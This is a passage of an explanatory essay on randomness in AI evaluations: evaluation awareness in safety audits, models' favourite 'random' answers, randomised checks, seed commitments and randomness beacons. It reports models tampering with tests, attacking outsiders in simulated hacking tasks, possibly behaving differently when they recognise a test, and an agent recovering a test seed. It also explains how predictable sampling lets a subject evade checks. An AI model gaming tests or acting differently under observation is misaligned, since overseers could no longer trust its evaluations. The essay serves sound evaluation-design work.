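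High-stakes scenarios do not explain the whole gap. Ahlqvist and colleagues also re-created 50 real coding sessions from the user's first message and compared each copy with the original. Neither method alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Both sessions in each pair had the same task, so the clues had to come from how the auditor played the user and simulated the environment.

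### Favourite numbers

When a model writes a scenario, it must also choose details that should be arbitrary, such as names, dates and amounts. Language models do this badly, at least when asked directly. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten short requests in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, including requests for a random number from 1 to 100, a random word, a city, an animal and a coin flip. Most models answered each request 30 times in each language, while the more expensive models answered 15 times. Bruckner left the models' normal random sampling of words on.

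When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often, Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often, and GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57. If Qwen3-Max had a 90% chance of answering 42 each time, it would do so 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time, so its true rate is probably higher. That would put the min-entropy of its answer below about 0.15 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for a uniformly random choice. The number 42 is also the most common random seed in Kaggle submissions.

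Across all the requests and languages, the most common answer had a median share of 71%, or about half a bit of min-entropy. The answers also differed enough between models to help identify them. Bruckner assigned models to their families with 59.5% accuracy, compared with 18.4% by chance. When checking whether a service was running the model it advertised, the error rate was 7.3% with the full set of questions and 10.6% with about 120 one-word answers.

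Longer lists contain similar patterns. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) uses lists of 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 to identify which of 51 models wrote them, and provides 5,036 such lists as a benchmark. It also describes an earlier method by Richardeau and colleagues, which identifies models by applying statistics from randomness tests to sequences made from two symbols.

These experiments do not cover every way a model can choose. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before they answer, so the results describe immediate responses. A model that can run code could call a pseudorandom generator instead of choosing a number itself.

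### Do invented details reveal a test?

Scenarios written by models may well contain the same sort of favourites. If an auditor keeps choosing the same surname for a manager or the same figure for an invoice, a model that has seen many such scenarios could learn to associate those details with tests. A new seed would not help if the auditor's preferences stayed the same, because the repetition would be a generator regularity, and the generator here is a language model.

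None of the studies described here measured this directly. They did not count repeated names, amounts or identifiers in audits, or test whether replacing them made the audits harder to recognise. The evidence for each part of the argument is uneven:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models have favourite answers when asked for a random choice | Measured in 165 models by Bruckner |
| Artificial-looking inputs make models suspect a test | Models' own explanations, as sorted by Needham's team and by Singh and Chaudhary |
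| The writing style of a model affects whether a transcript looks like a test | Measured by Li and colleagues |
| Invented details in audits repeat from one scenario to the next | Inferred from the favourite answers |
| Models use those repeated details to recognise a test | Inferred |

The closest evidence concerns writing style. Li and colleagues took real coding sessions involving six different models and had each model judge how test-like every session seemed. Although every session was real, the identity of the assistant explained 11.25% of the variation in these judgments. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most realistic. The effect came mainly from writing style, not from differences in what users had asked for. Having the judging model rewrite up to the last nine messages didn't remove it.

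That experiment concerned the assistant's side of real conversations, not the invented parts of a test. Bruckner's method also needed about a hundred answers to fixed questions, while one scenario contains only a few arbitrary choices, each shaped by the surrounding story. Recognising that a model wrote something is also different from recognising a test, because real users paste in model-written text and automated systems send it.

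Researchers could settle much of this by generating many scenarios from the same instructions, counting the repeated details, and replacing those details with independently drawn ones. If models still recognized the tests as often, the repeated details would not be an important clue. They may well matter less than the implausible situations and overly tidy code that the judges mention.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

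A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, in which case the result holds. Kissane and colleagues found some support for this, as making their audits more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with tests. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, tampered slightly more in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large. Even the improved audits were judged less realistic than real transcripts in about two-thirds of comparisons, so they may not have been convincing enough to reveal a difference. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain.

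The UK's AI Security Institute gave eight models simulated hacking challenges and recorded whether they attacked anyone who was not part of the task (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It still tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, which its instructions prohibited even in a simulation. Recognising the simulation did not make it behave well, and believing that nobody could be harmed may have made it more willing to attack.

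The results for Anthropic's models suggest the opposite effect. Claude Mythos 5 attempted such a delivery in 60% of runs and considered in only 2% that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Later Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often and attempted a delivery in at most 1% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether training made the newer models behave better or whether they held back because they recognised the test.

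If a model decides that the people around it are simulated, it may take risks that it would avoid in real life, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may be more careful than usual if it decides that someone is checking its conduct. Models can also mistake real situations for artificial ones. During a real incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on people outside an exercise while stating that they were simulated. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes classed ordinary coding sessions as tests, and that real conversations containing harmful requests seemed especially artificial to it.

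Comparing realistic and unrealistic audits does not isolate the effect of a model recognising that it is being tested, because the scenario usually changes as well. In the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, more realistic audits led to more worrying behaviour from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and less from GPT-5.5. But the realistic versions were also more gradual and less openly harmful. They rarely put GPT-5.5 in the situations that had previously prompted it to take drastic action, such as emailing a regulator.

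Experiments that alter the model's internal state instead of the prompt avoid this problem. Li and colleagues cite several in which strengthening or suppressing signals linked to evaluation awareness changed safety-related behaviour. These experiments are better evidence that recognising a test can affect what a model does, although the alterations may also disturb other parts of its processing.

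## When does a test need cryptographically strong randomness?

A test needs cryptographically strong randomness when the system under test would gain by predicting the random choices and might be able to do so. If either condition fails, an ordinary generator is usually good enough.

### Subjects that can react

A language model that answers a list of questions once, without tools or memory of earlier tests, is a non-adaptive subject. Its answers can't depend on how the evaluator drew the list. An adaptive subject can change its behavior in response to the random choices or anything it learns about them. The kernel searches were adaptive because each new kernel depended on results from the same three settings. Gallego argues that benchmark designers still mostly assume a model that can't react to the samples they score it on.

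Adaptation can also happen outside the model. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on a public quiz. Even if no version reacted to the questions, the company used the scores to choose the winner, so the winning score is probably a little too high. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, stress that such feedback need not be malicious. For example, a film service's recommendations influence what people watch, and what they watch becomes the data for the next recommendations.

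Textbook guarantees for randomised algorithms hold for any data that do not depend on the algorithm's random choices. In a randomised check, most random choices expose any given wrong answer, but each choice usually lets some wrong answer pass. The checker will therefore probably catch a mistake if the subject has to answer before learning the random choice. A subject that learns the choice first can look for a wrong answer that will pass.

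### Checking a matrix product

This order is crucial to a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. Suppose someone claims that AB = C. The checker makes a vector r, a list of n numbers, by tossing a coin to set each one to 0 or 1, and then compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3 million multiplications for the same n.

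The two results always agree if C is correct, and agree with probability at most 1/2 if C is wrong. To see why, suppose C is wrong. Then D = C − AB has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Row i of Dr equals d × r_j plus terms that do not involve r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of r_j can make the total zero.

For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose the claimed product has a 9 in place of the 8:

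| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Fails |

Twenty rounds with independent vectors reduce the chance that a wrong product passes to at most 1 in 2^20, which is less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, the twenty rounds take only about 60 million multiplications.

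All of this assumes that the claimant chose C without knowing the vectors. If the checker always uses (1, 0), the second column of C never enters the calculation, so the claimant can put anything there. Adding more rounds with known vectors does not fix the check. For any matrix larger than 20 × 20, some error is certain to pass all twenty rounds, because twenty linear equations in more than twenty unknowns always have a nonzero solution.

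The check is useful for AI because neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices. *Slalom* (2018) uses it to let a secure part of a processor verify calculations it delegates to untrusted hardware. The secure part can reuse a random vector as long as it keeps the vector secret, and n checks with the same vector raise the chance of error at most n-fold. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on verifiable language-model inference, describes a version that draws the vector's entries from a larger set of numbers. The chance of error in one round is then at most one divided by the size of that set. With two billion possible values, a million checks with the same secret vector would let a wrong result through with probability at most 1 in 2,000.

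### Spot checks

Suppose 5% of a company's records are bad, and an auditor draws 60 at random. Each draw misses the bad records with probability 0.95, so all 60 miss them with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Rarer faults require much larger samples:

| Share of bad records | Chance that 60 draws find none | Draws needed to get this below 5% | Draws needed to get it below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
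| 1% | 55% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 | 270 |
| 20% | 0.00015% | 14 | 62 |

These figures do not hold if the subject knows the sample in advance. It can prepare the 60 sampled records properly and leave errors in the other 9,940 of the 10,000. The audit finds no errors, although the true error rate is 99.4%.

The subject of a test can sometimes cheat without knowing the exact sample. Suppose the audit software chooses 60 records out of a million, using a seed between 0 and 9,999. About 55% of the records will appear in none of the 10,000 possible samples. Anyone who runs the software with every seed can list those records, and the audit will miss any errors in them whichever seed the auditor picks.

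Even a secret seed does not fully make up for a weak generator. Suppose an auditor uses the toy generator from the first section to inspect records numbered 0 to 15, taking one output to choose a record and the next to choose a question about it. Because odd and even outputs alternate, the auditor will see only odd-numbered records or only even-numbered ones, depending on the seed. If all the even-numbered records are false, an auditor who chooses eight records independently will miss them all in one audit out of 256 on average, but an auditor who chooses eight with the toy generator will miss them all half the time. A subject that knows the design could arrange its false records this way without knowing the seed.

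### Unpredictable questions in proofs

Cryptographers have studied the most demanding version of this problem in interactive proofs, where a powerful computer (the prover) convinces a weaker one (the verifier) that a claim is true by answering a series of random questions. The guarantee holds only if the prover gives each answer without knowing the next question. The two sides could have agreed on the questions beforehand, so a transcript of the exchange, like a published test score, convinces outsiders only if they trust that the questions were unpredictable.

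Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains the idea with a homework check. A student solves 100 problems and locks each answer in its own box. The professor then draws ten numbers from a hat, and the student opens those boxes. If 20 of the answers are wrong, the professor has about a 9.5% chance of seeing none of them. A student who knew the numbers beforehand could pass with only those ten answers correct.

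In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do without the professor. The student applies a hash function to the locked answers to work out which boxes to open, and anyone can check the calculation later. In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that this method is secure if the hash function behaves like a source of pure randomness, which real hash functions only approximate.

Under this method, the student can calculate which questions he will get, but he can't easily control them. If he dislikes the ten numbers, he can change an answer and calculate again. With a 9.5% chance of success each time, he would need about ten or eleven attempts on average. Designers therefore have to make a lucky draw so rare that no feasible number of attempts would produce one.

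In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a commercially available proof system of this kind could certify false statements, whichever hash function it used. The system certifies that a program produces a certain output, and it computes its questions partly from the program. The researchers designed a program that could compute those questions and arrange its calculation to pass them. They also showed how to embed it in other programs without changing their normal results.

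Polyhedra, which offers the system, quickly issued a patch, and Eylon Yogev and Gal Arnon proposed another fix a month later. Both fixes require the program being examined to be less complex than the hash function, so that it can't contain the code to calculate the questions. Rothblum warned that other attacks might still exist.

Cryptographers disagree about the practical danger. Yogev told Quanta Magazine that someone could easily use the attack to steal money, and Ran Canetti thinks malicious code could go unnoticed in a complicated program. Justin Thaler is more worried about ordinary programming errors for now. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, expects no practical attacks because the vulnerable situations are still highly contrived. Evaluators of AI systems can usually avoid the problem by drawing new questions after the subject has submitted its answers,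 so they don't need to compute the questions from the answers.

### Which generators are strong enough?

The proofs above assume true coin tosses, whereas evaluators use pseudorandom generators. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, proves that a cryptographic generator with a random seed can replace the coin tosses in any efficient procedure. Even a malicious person using any feasible amount of computation has only a negligible chance of finding an input that makes the procedure behave noticeably differently than it would with true coin tosses.

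The proof works by contradiction. If someone could find such an input, anyone could use it to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, by running the procedure on that input with the sequence in question as its randomness and checking how the procedure behaved. But by definition, no feasible method can do this for a cryptographic generator.

In a test, the procedure is the evaluator's check and the input is the subject's answer, so a subject can't arrange its errors to suit a cryptographic generator, as it could with the toy example. Goldreich notes that the result extends to procedures in which several parties exchange messages, which covers tests with many rounds. The theorem assumes that the searcher does not know the seed, so the guarantee no longer holds if the seed leaks. It also assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.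 Most cryptographers believe that these exist, but nobody has proved it.

Turning randomised algorithms into deterministic ones takes a much weaker generator than cryptography does. Nisan and Wigderson's *Hardness vs. Randomness* describes a method that runs the algorithm once for every possible seed and takes a majority vote. The generator's output has to look random only to algorithms below a size the designer knows in advance, so the generator may take longer to run than they do. This requires weaker assumptions than cryptography does, and for one very restricted type of circuit, Nisan and Wigderson needed no unproved assumption.

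Such a generator would be a poor choice for testing a capable model. The method works only if there are few enough seeds to try them all, and a model with enough computing time could do the same. A cryptographic generator has to withstand observers with more computing power than it uses. Evaluators need that margin because they may use the same benchmark on models that did not exist when they designed it.

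General-purpose generators such as the Mersenne Twister provide neither guarantee. This rarely matters for a subject that can't react, because there is no reason to expect its errors to correlate with the generator's flaws.

### Four questions about a test

These results suggest four questions for deciding how strong a test's randomness needs to be.

- **Can the subject see the generator's outputs, code or seed?** Woodruff and Zhou distinguish black-box adversaries, who see only an algorithm's outputs, from white-box adversaries, who also see its internal state and random bits. A model that can read the test software's memory has white-box access, and a stronger generator won't keep anything secret from it.
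- **Can it compute?** In Goldreich's version of the coin-toss story, a player with precise measurements of the spinning coin still wins only half the time if he can't process them before it lands. An agent that can run programs is much better placed than a small game-playing network.
- **Does it gain from predicting correctly?** The gain may come from a training reward, from developers who keep the best-scoring version, or from a model's own aims.
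- **Will anyone use the test again?** Each use reveals more cases and gives the subject, or its developers, more time to search for a seed.

Gain matters most, because a subject that gains nothing has no reason to exploit a pattern even if it could. The table applies the questions to four common kinds of test:

| Test | What the subject sees | Can it compute? | Does it gain? | Reused? | What the test needs |
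|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static quiz without tools | The questions | Very little | Only if developers train on the quiz or select models by score | Often | New questions; an ordinary generator will do |
| Game benchmark | Screen images, over millions of frames | Only inside its own network | Yes, through the training reward | Yes | Many new levels and seeds that do not repeat |
| Coding test with tools | The inputs and often the test code | Yes | Yes, if it is optimising its score | Yes | A cryptographic generator, a long secret seed and new inputs for each run |
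| Safety audit | The scenarios and perhaps the audit rules | Often | Possibly | Often | A secret sample, preferably drawn after the behaviour has taken place |

The game benchmark is the hardest to judge. The transformers that learned to predict small generators were trained specifically on raw outputs, whereas a game agent sees only pictures. An ordinary generator with a long new seed for every game is therefore probably enough against today's agents. But the evaluator can easily add protection by drawing each level's seed from a cryptographic generator and using a fast generator for everything else. An agent that worked out the fast generator's state on one level would then learn nothing about the next.

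The case for strong randomness is clearest in coding tests. The agent that recovered a seed in Shao and colleagues' constructed test had everything covered by the four questions except a reason to wait for a second attempt. A 32-bit seed would be a weak defence against such an agent, which could try every possible seed.

A safety auditor can keep a model from predicting which sessions will be checked by drawing a long random seed after the model has finished. If the auditor has to choose the sessions in advance, the list must stay secret until the last session ends. The auditor also needs a large enough sample. A model that misbehaves in one session out of 10,000 will escape 60 random checks 99.4% of the time, and the auditor would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching it.

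### What strong randomness cannot fix

If a test has only three possible settings, the subject can prepare for all three, even if a perfect random generator chooses among them. This is not always harmful. Gallego reports that, for one hash function, Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for all three input widths announced in the instructions and tuned each equally well, and that its modest gain carried over to the held-out setting. But such a test can't show how the program would handle a fourth width.

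Stronger randomness doesn't make up for leaked answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of a question pool and can solve 60% of the rest. Its expected score on a random selection is 80%, however strong the generator. Similarly, choosing at random among a million variations of a scenario achieves little if the model can recognise every one as a test. Randomly mixing tests with real work also helps only if the model can't tell them apart.

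Even perfect coin tosses can fail when the subject sees the results as it goes along. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (2019) shows this with a program that receives numbers between 0 and 1 and tosses a coin to decide whether to keep each one. An adversary submits 0.5 first. If the program keeps it, the adversary moves to the upper half of the range and submits 0.75; otherwise, it moves to the lower half and submits 0.25. It continues in this way, always submitting the midpoint of the remaining range.

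Suppose the program keeps 0.5, rejects 0.75, keeps 0.625 and rejects 0.6875. Both numbers it kept are smaller than both numbers it rejected. This pattern continues however long the game lasts, so the final sample consists of the smallest numbers, and its median is a very poor estimate of the median of the whole set. The adversary achieves this without predicting any coin toss. Its method needs finer numbers in every round, so it would soon stop working if the subject had only a few possible answers. An evaluator can prevent the attack by hiding which items are in the sample until the subject has submitted everything.

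Feedback can also reveal randomness that the evaluator has kept secret. One classic algorithm estimates the squared length of a vector by giving each entry a random plus or minus sign, adding the results and squaring the sum. For the vector (3, 4), it returns 49 if the two signs match and 1 if they differ, and these average to the correct answer, 25. Averaging over many independent sets of signs gives a reliable estimate for any vector that does not depend on the signs.

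Woodruff and Zhou describe an attack on this algorithm that works without access to the signs. It adds 1 to each entry in turn and keeps the change only if the estimate rises by enough, so the kept entries are those whose signs reinforce each other. With n entries, the true squared length is at most n, but the estimate grows in proportion to n^1.5. A stronger generator would not prevent the attack, because it uses the reported estimates. One defence uses techniques from differential privacy to hide the algorithm's internal randomness, which lets it answer more questions before the answers become unreliable. For benchmarks, Gallego's bound on score inflation also supports giving less detailed feedback.

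### The case for fixed seeds

Fixed, published seeds make a test reproducible, and they also let evaluators generate the cases once, check them for faults and collect human baseline scores. Evaluators can then compare a new model's results with earlier ones without retesting the older models.

Fixed seeds also make comparisons more precise. Suppose differences in difficulty between game levels give every agent's scores a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck, which is independent for each agent, has a standard deviation of 5 points. If two agents play 100 different levels each, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of 2.9 points. If they play the same 100 levels, the differences in difficulty cancel out and the standard error falls to 0.7. Without shared levels, each agent would have to play 1,700 levels to reach the same precision.

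However, an evaluator can get these benefits while keeping the seed secret during the test. The evaluator draws a seed, tests every agent on the same cases, and publishes the seed once all the results are in. The comparison is just as precise, and anyone with the software can then reproduce the cases. Developers can still use fixed public seeds for debugging.

After publishing a seed, the evaluator can't use the same cases to test later models. Those models need cases from a new seed, and comparing them precisely with older models requires running the older ones again on the new cases. That can be expensive, or impossible if a company has withdrawn a model. New cases may also need new human scores. The evaluator has to draw each seed independently, because someone who sees 1001 published could easily guess that the next round uses 1002. Disclosure is hardest for safety audits built on a small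 number of handwritten scenarios, since the evaluator may have no replacements.

A fixed public seed is better when the subject can't react, because keeping the seed secret would add effort without making the score more accurate. Secrecy is usually worth the extra effort when the subject can adapt. But it also makes it easier for an evaluator to try several seeds in private and use the most convenient one. Outsiders couldn't tell unless the evaluator had published a commitment to the seed beforehand, which is a value that fixes the choice without revealing it.

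## How can anyone check that test randomness was unpredictable?

The best evidence that test randomness was unpredictable is a public record showing that the evaluator and the developer each fixed their part of the test before the final random values existed. Statistical tests and inspections of the generator can expose faults. Nobody can establish unpredictability from the test cases alone, because predictable and unpredictable numbers can look the same.

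### What statistical tests can detect

A statistical test calculates a quantity from a sequence, such as the number of ones, and compares it with what fair coin tosses would give. The test produces a p-value, the probability that fair tosses would give a result at least as extreme. The best-known collection, NIST's SP 800-22 (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010), contains 15 tests, which typically run on a million bits. *TestU01* (L'Ecuyer and Simard, 2007) is a larger and more flexible collection.

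Failing a statistical test can be decisive evidence that a generator is faulty. Even a good generator gives p-values below 0.01 or above 0.99 about 2% of the time, so L'Ecuyer and Simard recommend repeating a test on new output when a result looks suspicious. If the generator is faulty, the p-value usually moves towards 0 or 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. They treat a p-value below 10^−10 as a clear failure.

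Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Each test can detect a different fault, and L'Ecuyer and Simard explain that no set of tests can guarantee that a generator is reliable. Saarinen's *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* shows that the sample generators described in SP 800-22 pass, although none is suitable for modern cryptography. One produces blocks of 512 bits whose last bit alternates between 0 and 1, like the odd and even numbers in the toy generator. Another outputs its entire state, so anyone who knows the formula can square one block to get the next. In a third, the same byte returns every 1,024 bytes.

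These tests cannot show whether the seed was secret. Suppose an evaluator runs a sound cryptographic generator from the seed 42 and publishes that seed on the benchmark's home page. The p-values depend only on the sequence, so they would be the same if nobody else knew the seed. Saarinen points out that standard cryptographic algorithms pass with no secret seed. Even Li and Zeng's transformer-based generator passed most of the NIST tests.

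NIST accepts much of this criticism. It had already stated in its summary of SP 800-22 that statistical testing cannot replace cryptanalysis, and it has decided to revise the document and reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators (NIST, 2022). NIST still lists the 2010 version. *Testing the Tests* documents errors in that version's text and reference software, including imprecise constants and wrong example calculations.

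Specialists disagree about whether such tests should be used in cryptography. L'Ecuyer and Simard consider them even more necessary there, because the mathematics of cryptographic generators makes it hard to prove that their output is evenly spread. Saarinen considers SP 800-22 harmful because a pass gives people false confidence. Using a failed test as a warning is consistent with both positions.

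Outsiders who want to check an AI test also rarely have enough data. One hundred problem sizes, each drawn from 100,000 possibilities, contain only about 1,700 bits of randomness.

### Examining the generator and its seed

Inspecting how a generator works and where its seed comes from reveals more. NIST's SP 800-90 series sets standards for this in three parts. Part A specifies generators built from hash functions and ciphers. Part B covers entropy sources, the devices or processes that supply unpredictable seeds, and Part C explains how to combine the two.

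The series is complete, although part A is being revised. Part B dates from 2018, and NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) announced the final version of part C on 25 September 2025. The first revision of part A remains in force. NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) invited suggestions for a second revision, which will add a generator based on a newer family of hash functions. ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026), the listing for an April 2026 conference talk, describes the second revision as still in progress.

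According to Saarinen, reviewers doing a proper examination look for a proof that predicting the algorithm's output would require breaking a well-studied cipher or hash function. They also feed chosen seeds into the software and compare its output with known correct answers. This second check could have caught Debian's fault, because the broken generator ignored data that should have changed its output.

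The entropy source has no correct output to compare against, so reviewers model the physical process mathematically, use the model to estimate the min-entropy, and check whether the device behaves as the model predicts. They need the raw measurements for this, because hashing makes even a weak source's output look random without adding any min-entropy.

An examination of this kind shows that a generator can produce unpredictable numbers, but not that an evaluator used it properly on a particular day. Tipton's lottery machines behaved normally on all but a few dates. Even with a generator that works properly, an evaluator could draw fifty seeds and keep the one they preferred.

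### Committing to a seed

Both the auditor and the party being audited may have a reason to cheat. The audited party gains from knowing the sample in advance, as in the spot checks described earlier. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) points out that the auditor can cheat too. A quality inspector who secretly controlled the sample could, with an insider's help, find too many faults or too few.

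An evaluator can guard against both with a commitment and a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes fresh random values at fixed times. The commitment uses a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the input or find two inputs with the same hash. The procedure has six steps:

1. The evaluator publishes a hash of the program that generates the test cases. It also announces the number of cases, the beacon it will use and the exact time of the beacon value.
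2. The evaluator draws a secret 256-bit seed, s, from a sound source and publishes its hash, H(s).
3. The developer freezes the system under test and publishes a hash of its weights, instructions and supporting software.
4. At the announced time, the beacon publishes a value, r. The evaluator hashes s and r together to get the seed for the test.
5. The evaluator generates the cases and runs the test, keeping s secret.
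6. After the last run, the evaluator publishes s, the program and the results. Anyone can check s against H(s), look up r and regenerate the cases.

A small example shows why the evaluator combines two numbers. If seeds run from 0 to 15, the evaluator can add s and r and take the remainder after dividing by 16. When s is 7 and r is 12, the test seed is 3. Because r is random, all 16 seeds are equally likely, so the evaluator gains nothing by choosing s dishonestly. A developer who sees that r is 12 still learns nothing about the test seed, provided that s was random and stays secret. The hash serves the same purpose for longer numbers.

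Either number alone can be exploited. With a commitment alone, the evaluator could try 1,000 seeds on the system, then publish the hash of the one that gave the result they preferred. With a beacon alone, everyone learns the test seed as soon as the value appears. That may not matter for a frozen system with no tools, but an agent with internet access could look up the value and generate the test cases itself.

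The secret seed s also needs high min-entropy, because anyone who has H(s) can check a guess at s. If s were a number from 0 to 9,999, the developer could hash every candidate in well under a second and find the one that matched, so publishing the hash of such a weak seed would be worse than publishing nothing.

| Step | Cheating it prevents | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a hash of the program | The evaluator changes how it makes cases after seeing the beacon value | The program produces fair and varied cases, which they can check only at the end |
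| Publishing H(s) | The evaluator swaps the seed after seeing the results | The evaluator does not leak s to the developer |
| Freezing the system | The developer adjusts the system to suit the cases | The frozen system is the one that takes the test |
| Adding r | The evaluator tries many seeds and keeps the best | The beacon's operator does not collude with the evaluator |
| Revealing s | The evaluator replaces or drops inconvenient cases | The evaluator reports the system's real answers |

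An evaluator who dislikes a result could still claim a technical fault and start again with a new seed. A public, numbered list of every commitment would reveal the abandoned runs, but it couldn't show whether the faults were real.

Developers can discard results too. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the top scorer. Freezing a version before the test prevents this only if the developer must also declare how many versions it entered.

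### Dice, beacons and entangled photons

Colorado already uses a public procedure of this kind in its post-election audits. Members of the public roll a ten-sided die at an open meeting to produce a seed of at least 20 digits, and software uses the seed to choose which ballots to inspect. Twenty fair rolls give about 66 bits of min-entropy. The seed can be public because the counties submit their ballot records before the meeting, so knowing the sample before the inspection no longer helps anyone. Witnesses can see that nobody chose the digits, but everyone else has to rely on the witnesses or a recording.

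Beacons make such draws available to people who can't attend. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out to the agency that public randomness could help in auditing voting machines. NIST launched a prototype beacon in 2013 and now publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value carries a time stamp, a digital signature and the hash of the previous value, so the operator can't change an old one unnoticed.

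That chain protects past values, but a dishonest operator could still calculate future ones in advance and tell a friend. Kelsey and colleagues' design limits this by letting the operator insert outside values that nobody could have known earlier, such as another source's random numbers. It also lets users combine several beacons. Each beacon commits to a random value one minute and reveals it the next, so no operator can choose a value after seeing the others. The combined result is unpredictable if at least one beacon is honest, although a dishonest operator could still go offline instead of revealing its value.

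Users can't check some of a beacon's workings, such as whether the operator combined the output of two separate generators for each value, as the design requires. Kelsey and colleagues call such unverifiable commitments "beacon promises".

The beacon drand divides trust among several organisations, including Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and University College London. Each random value is a digital signature that a minimum number of members must produce jointly, and no smaller group can predict or bias it. In effect, drand is a cryptographic generator whose seed the members hold in pieces, so a large enough group of dishonest members could calculate every future value. drand's *Security model* also notes a special trust assumption when the group forms, because members must agree on a correct membership list.

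NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder announced a third type of beacon, CURBy, in June 2025. It uses pairs of entangled photons, particles of light whose measurements are linked even at a distance. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, measured the photons at two stations about 110 metres apart, too quickly for any signal to pass between them. The results matched more often than any prearranged set of answers would allow, which is evidence that nothing had fixed them beforehand.

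CURBy follows much the same order as the six steps. The university publishes its analysis settings before NIST collects any data. NIST then runs 15 million trials in about a minute and posts a hash of the results. The university's computers check that the data contain at least 820 bits of min-entropy and commit to using the next drand value. When that value appears, they use it to convert the data into 512 almost perfectly uniform bits. Each organisation's records include hashes of the others' records, so nobody can alter one part of the history without contradicting the rest.

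In its first 40 days, CURBy succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. Each value usually took 3.5 to 5.5 minutes to produce, though the detectors needed several hours of maintenance a day. Users still have to assume that the recording equipment is secure and accurate, and that the photon source did not influence the choice of measurements.

For an AI test, which of these beacons the evaluator uses probably matters much less than how they handle the secret seed. Either the NIST beacon or drand is more than enough if the evaluator states in advance the exact time of the beacon value they will use.

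Some AI benchmarks disclose their seeds. For example, the KernelBench protocol that Khan and colleagues describe uses the seed 42. Disclosing a seed doesn't show that the system couldn't have predicted the test cases. It is unclear whether any AI evaluator publishes a commitment to its secret seeds or draws them from a randomness beacon.

### Rerunning a test with fresh seeds

If a system has memorised the cases from an old seed, its score should fall on cases from a new one. But scores also differ by chance. Suppose a model answers 86 of 100 old questions correctly and 78 of 100 new ones. If the two sets are equally hard and the model has never seen either, chance alone will produce a gap of at least eight points in either direction about one time in seven.

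For two independent sets of n questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the gap is

√( 2p(1 − p) / n )

With an accuracy of 80%, this gives:

| Questions in each set | Standard error of the gap | Gap that luck exceeds only 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 points | 11.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |

An evaluator can usually generate unlimited new questions but can't enlarge the old set. If the old set has 100 questions, the standard error is still 4 points however many new ones are added, and chance alone would produce a gap of more than 7.8 points 5% of the time. The table also assumes that the questions are independent. A thousand questions about ten generated game worlds may provide little more information than ten questions, because questions about an unusually easy world will all tend to be easy.

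MLCommons, an industry group that runs the safety benchmark AILuminate, similarly warns users that the benchmark's results have considerable variance, partly because it can include only some of the unlimited possible prompts.

A gap too large to be luck may arise because the new cases are harder, not because the model memorised the old ones. *RLiD* suggests that its filtered puzzles may be harder in this way. To account for difficulty, the model under suspicion can be compared with one that finished training before the old seeds became public. If the earlier model drops by six points and the model under suspicion drops by eight, memorisation has to explain only the remaining two points, which may be due to luck.

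Equal performance on old and new seeds doesn't show that the randomness was unpredictable. An agent will do as well with new seeds if it relies on a regularity in the generator, or if it recovers the seed during the test, like the one in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Fresh seeds expose memorisation of particular cases, but changing the generator or using a longer secret seed is a better check for reliance on regularities and seed recovery.

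### Hidden cases and transcript reviews

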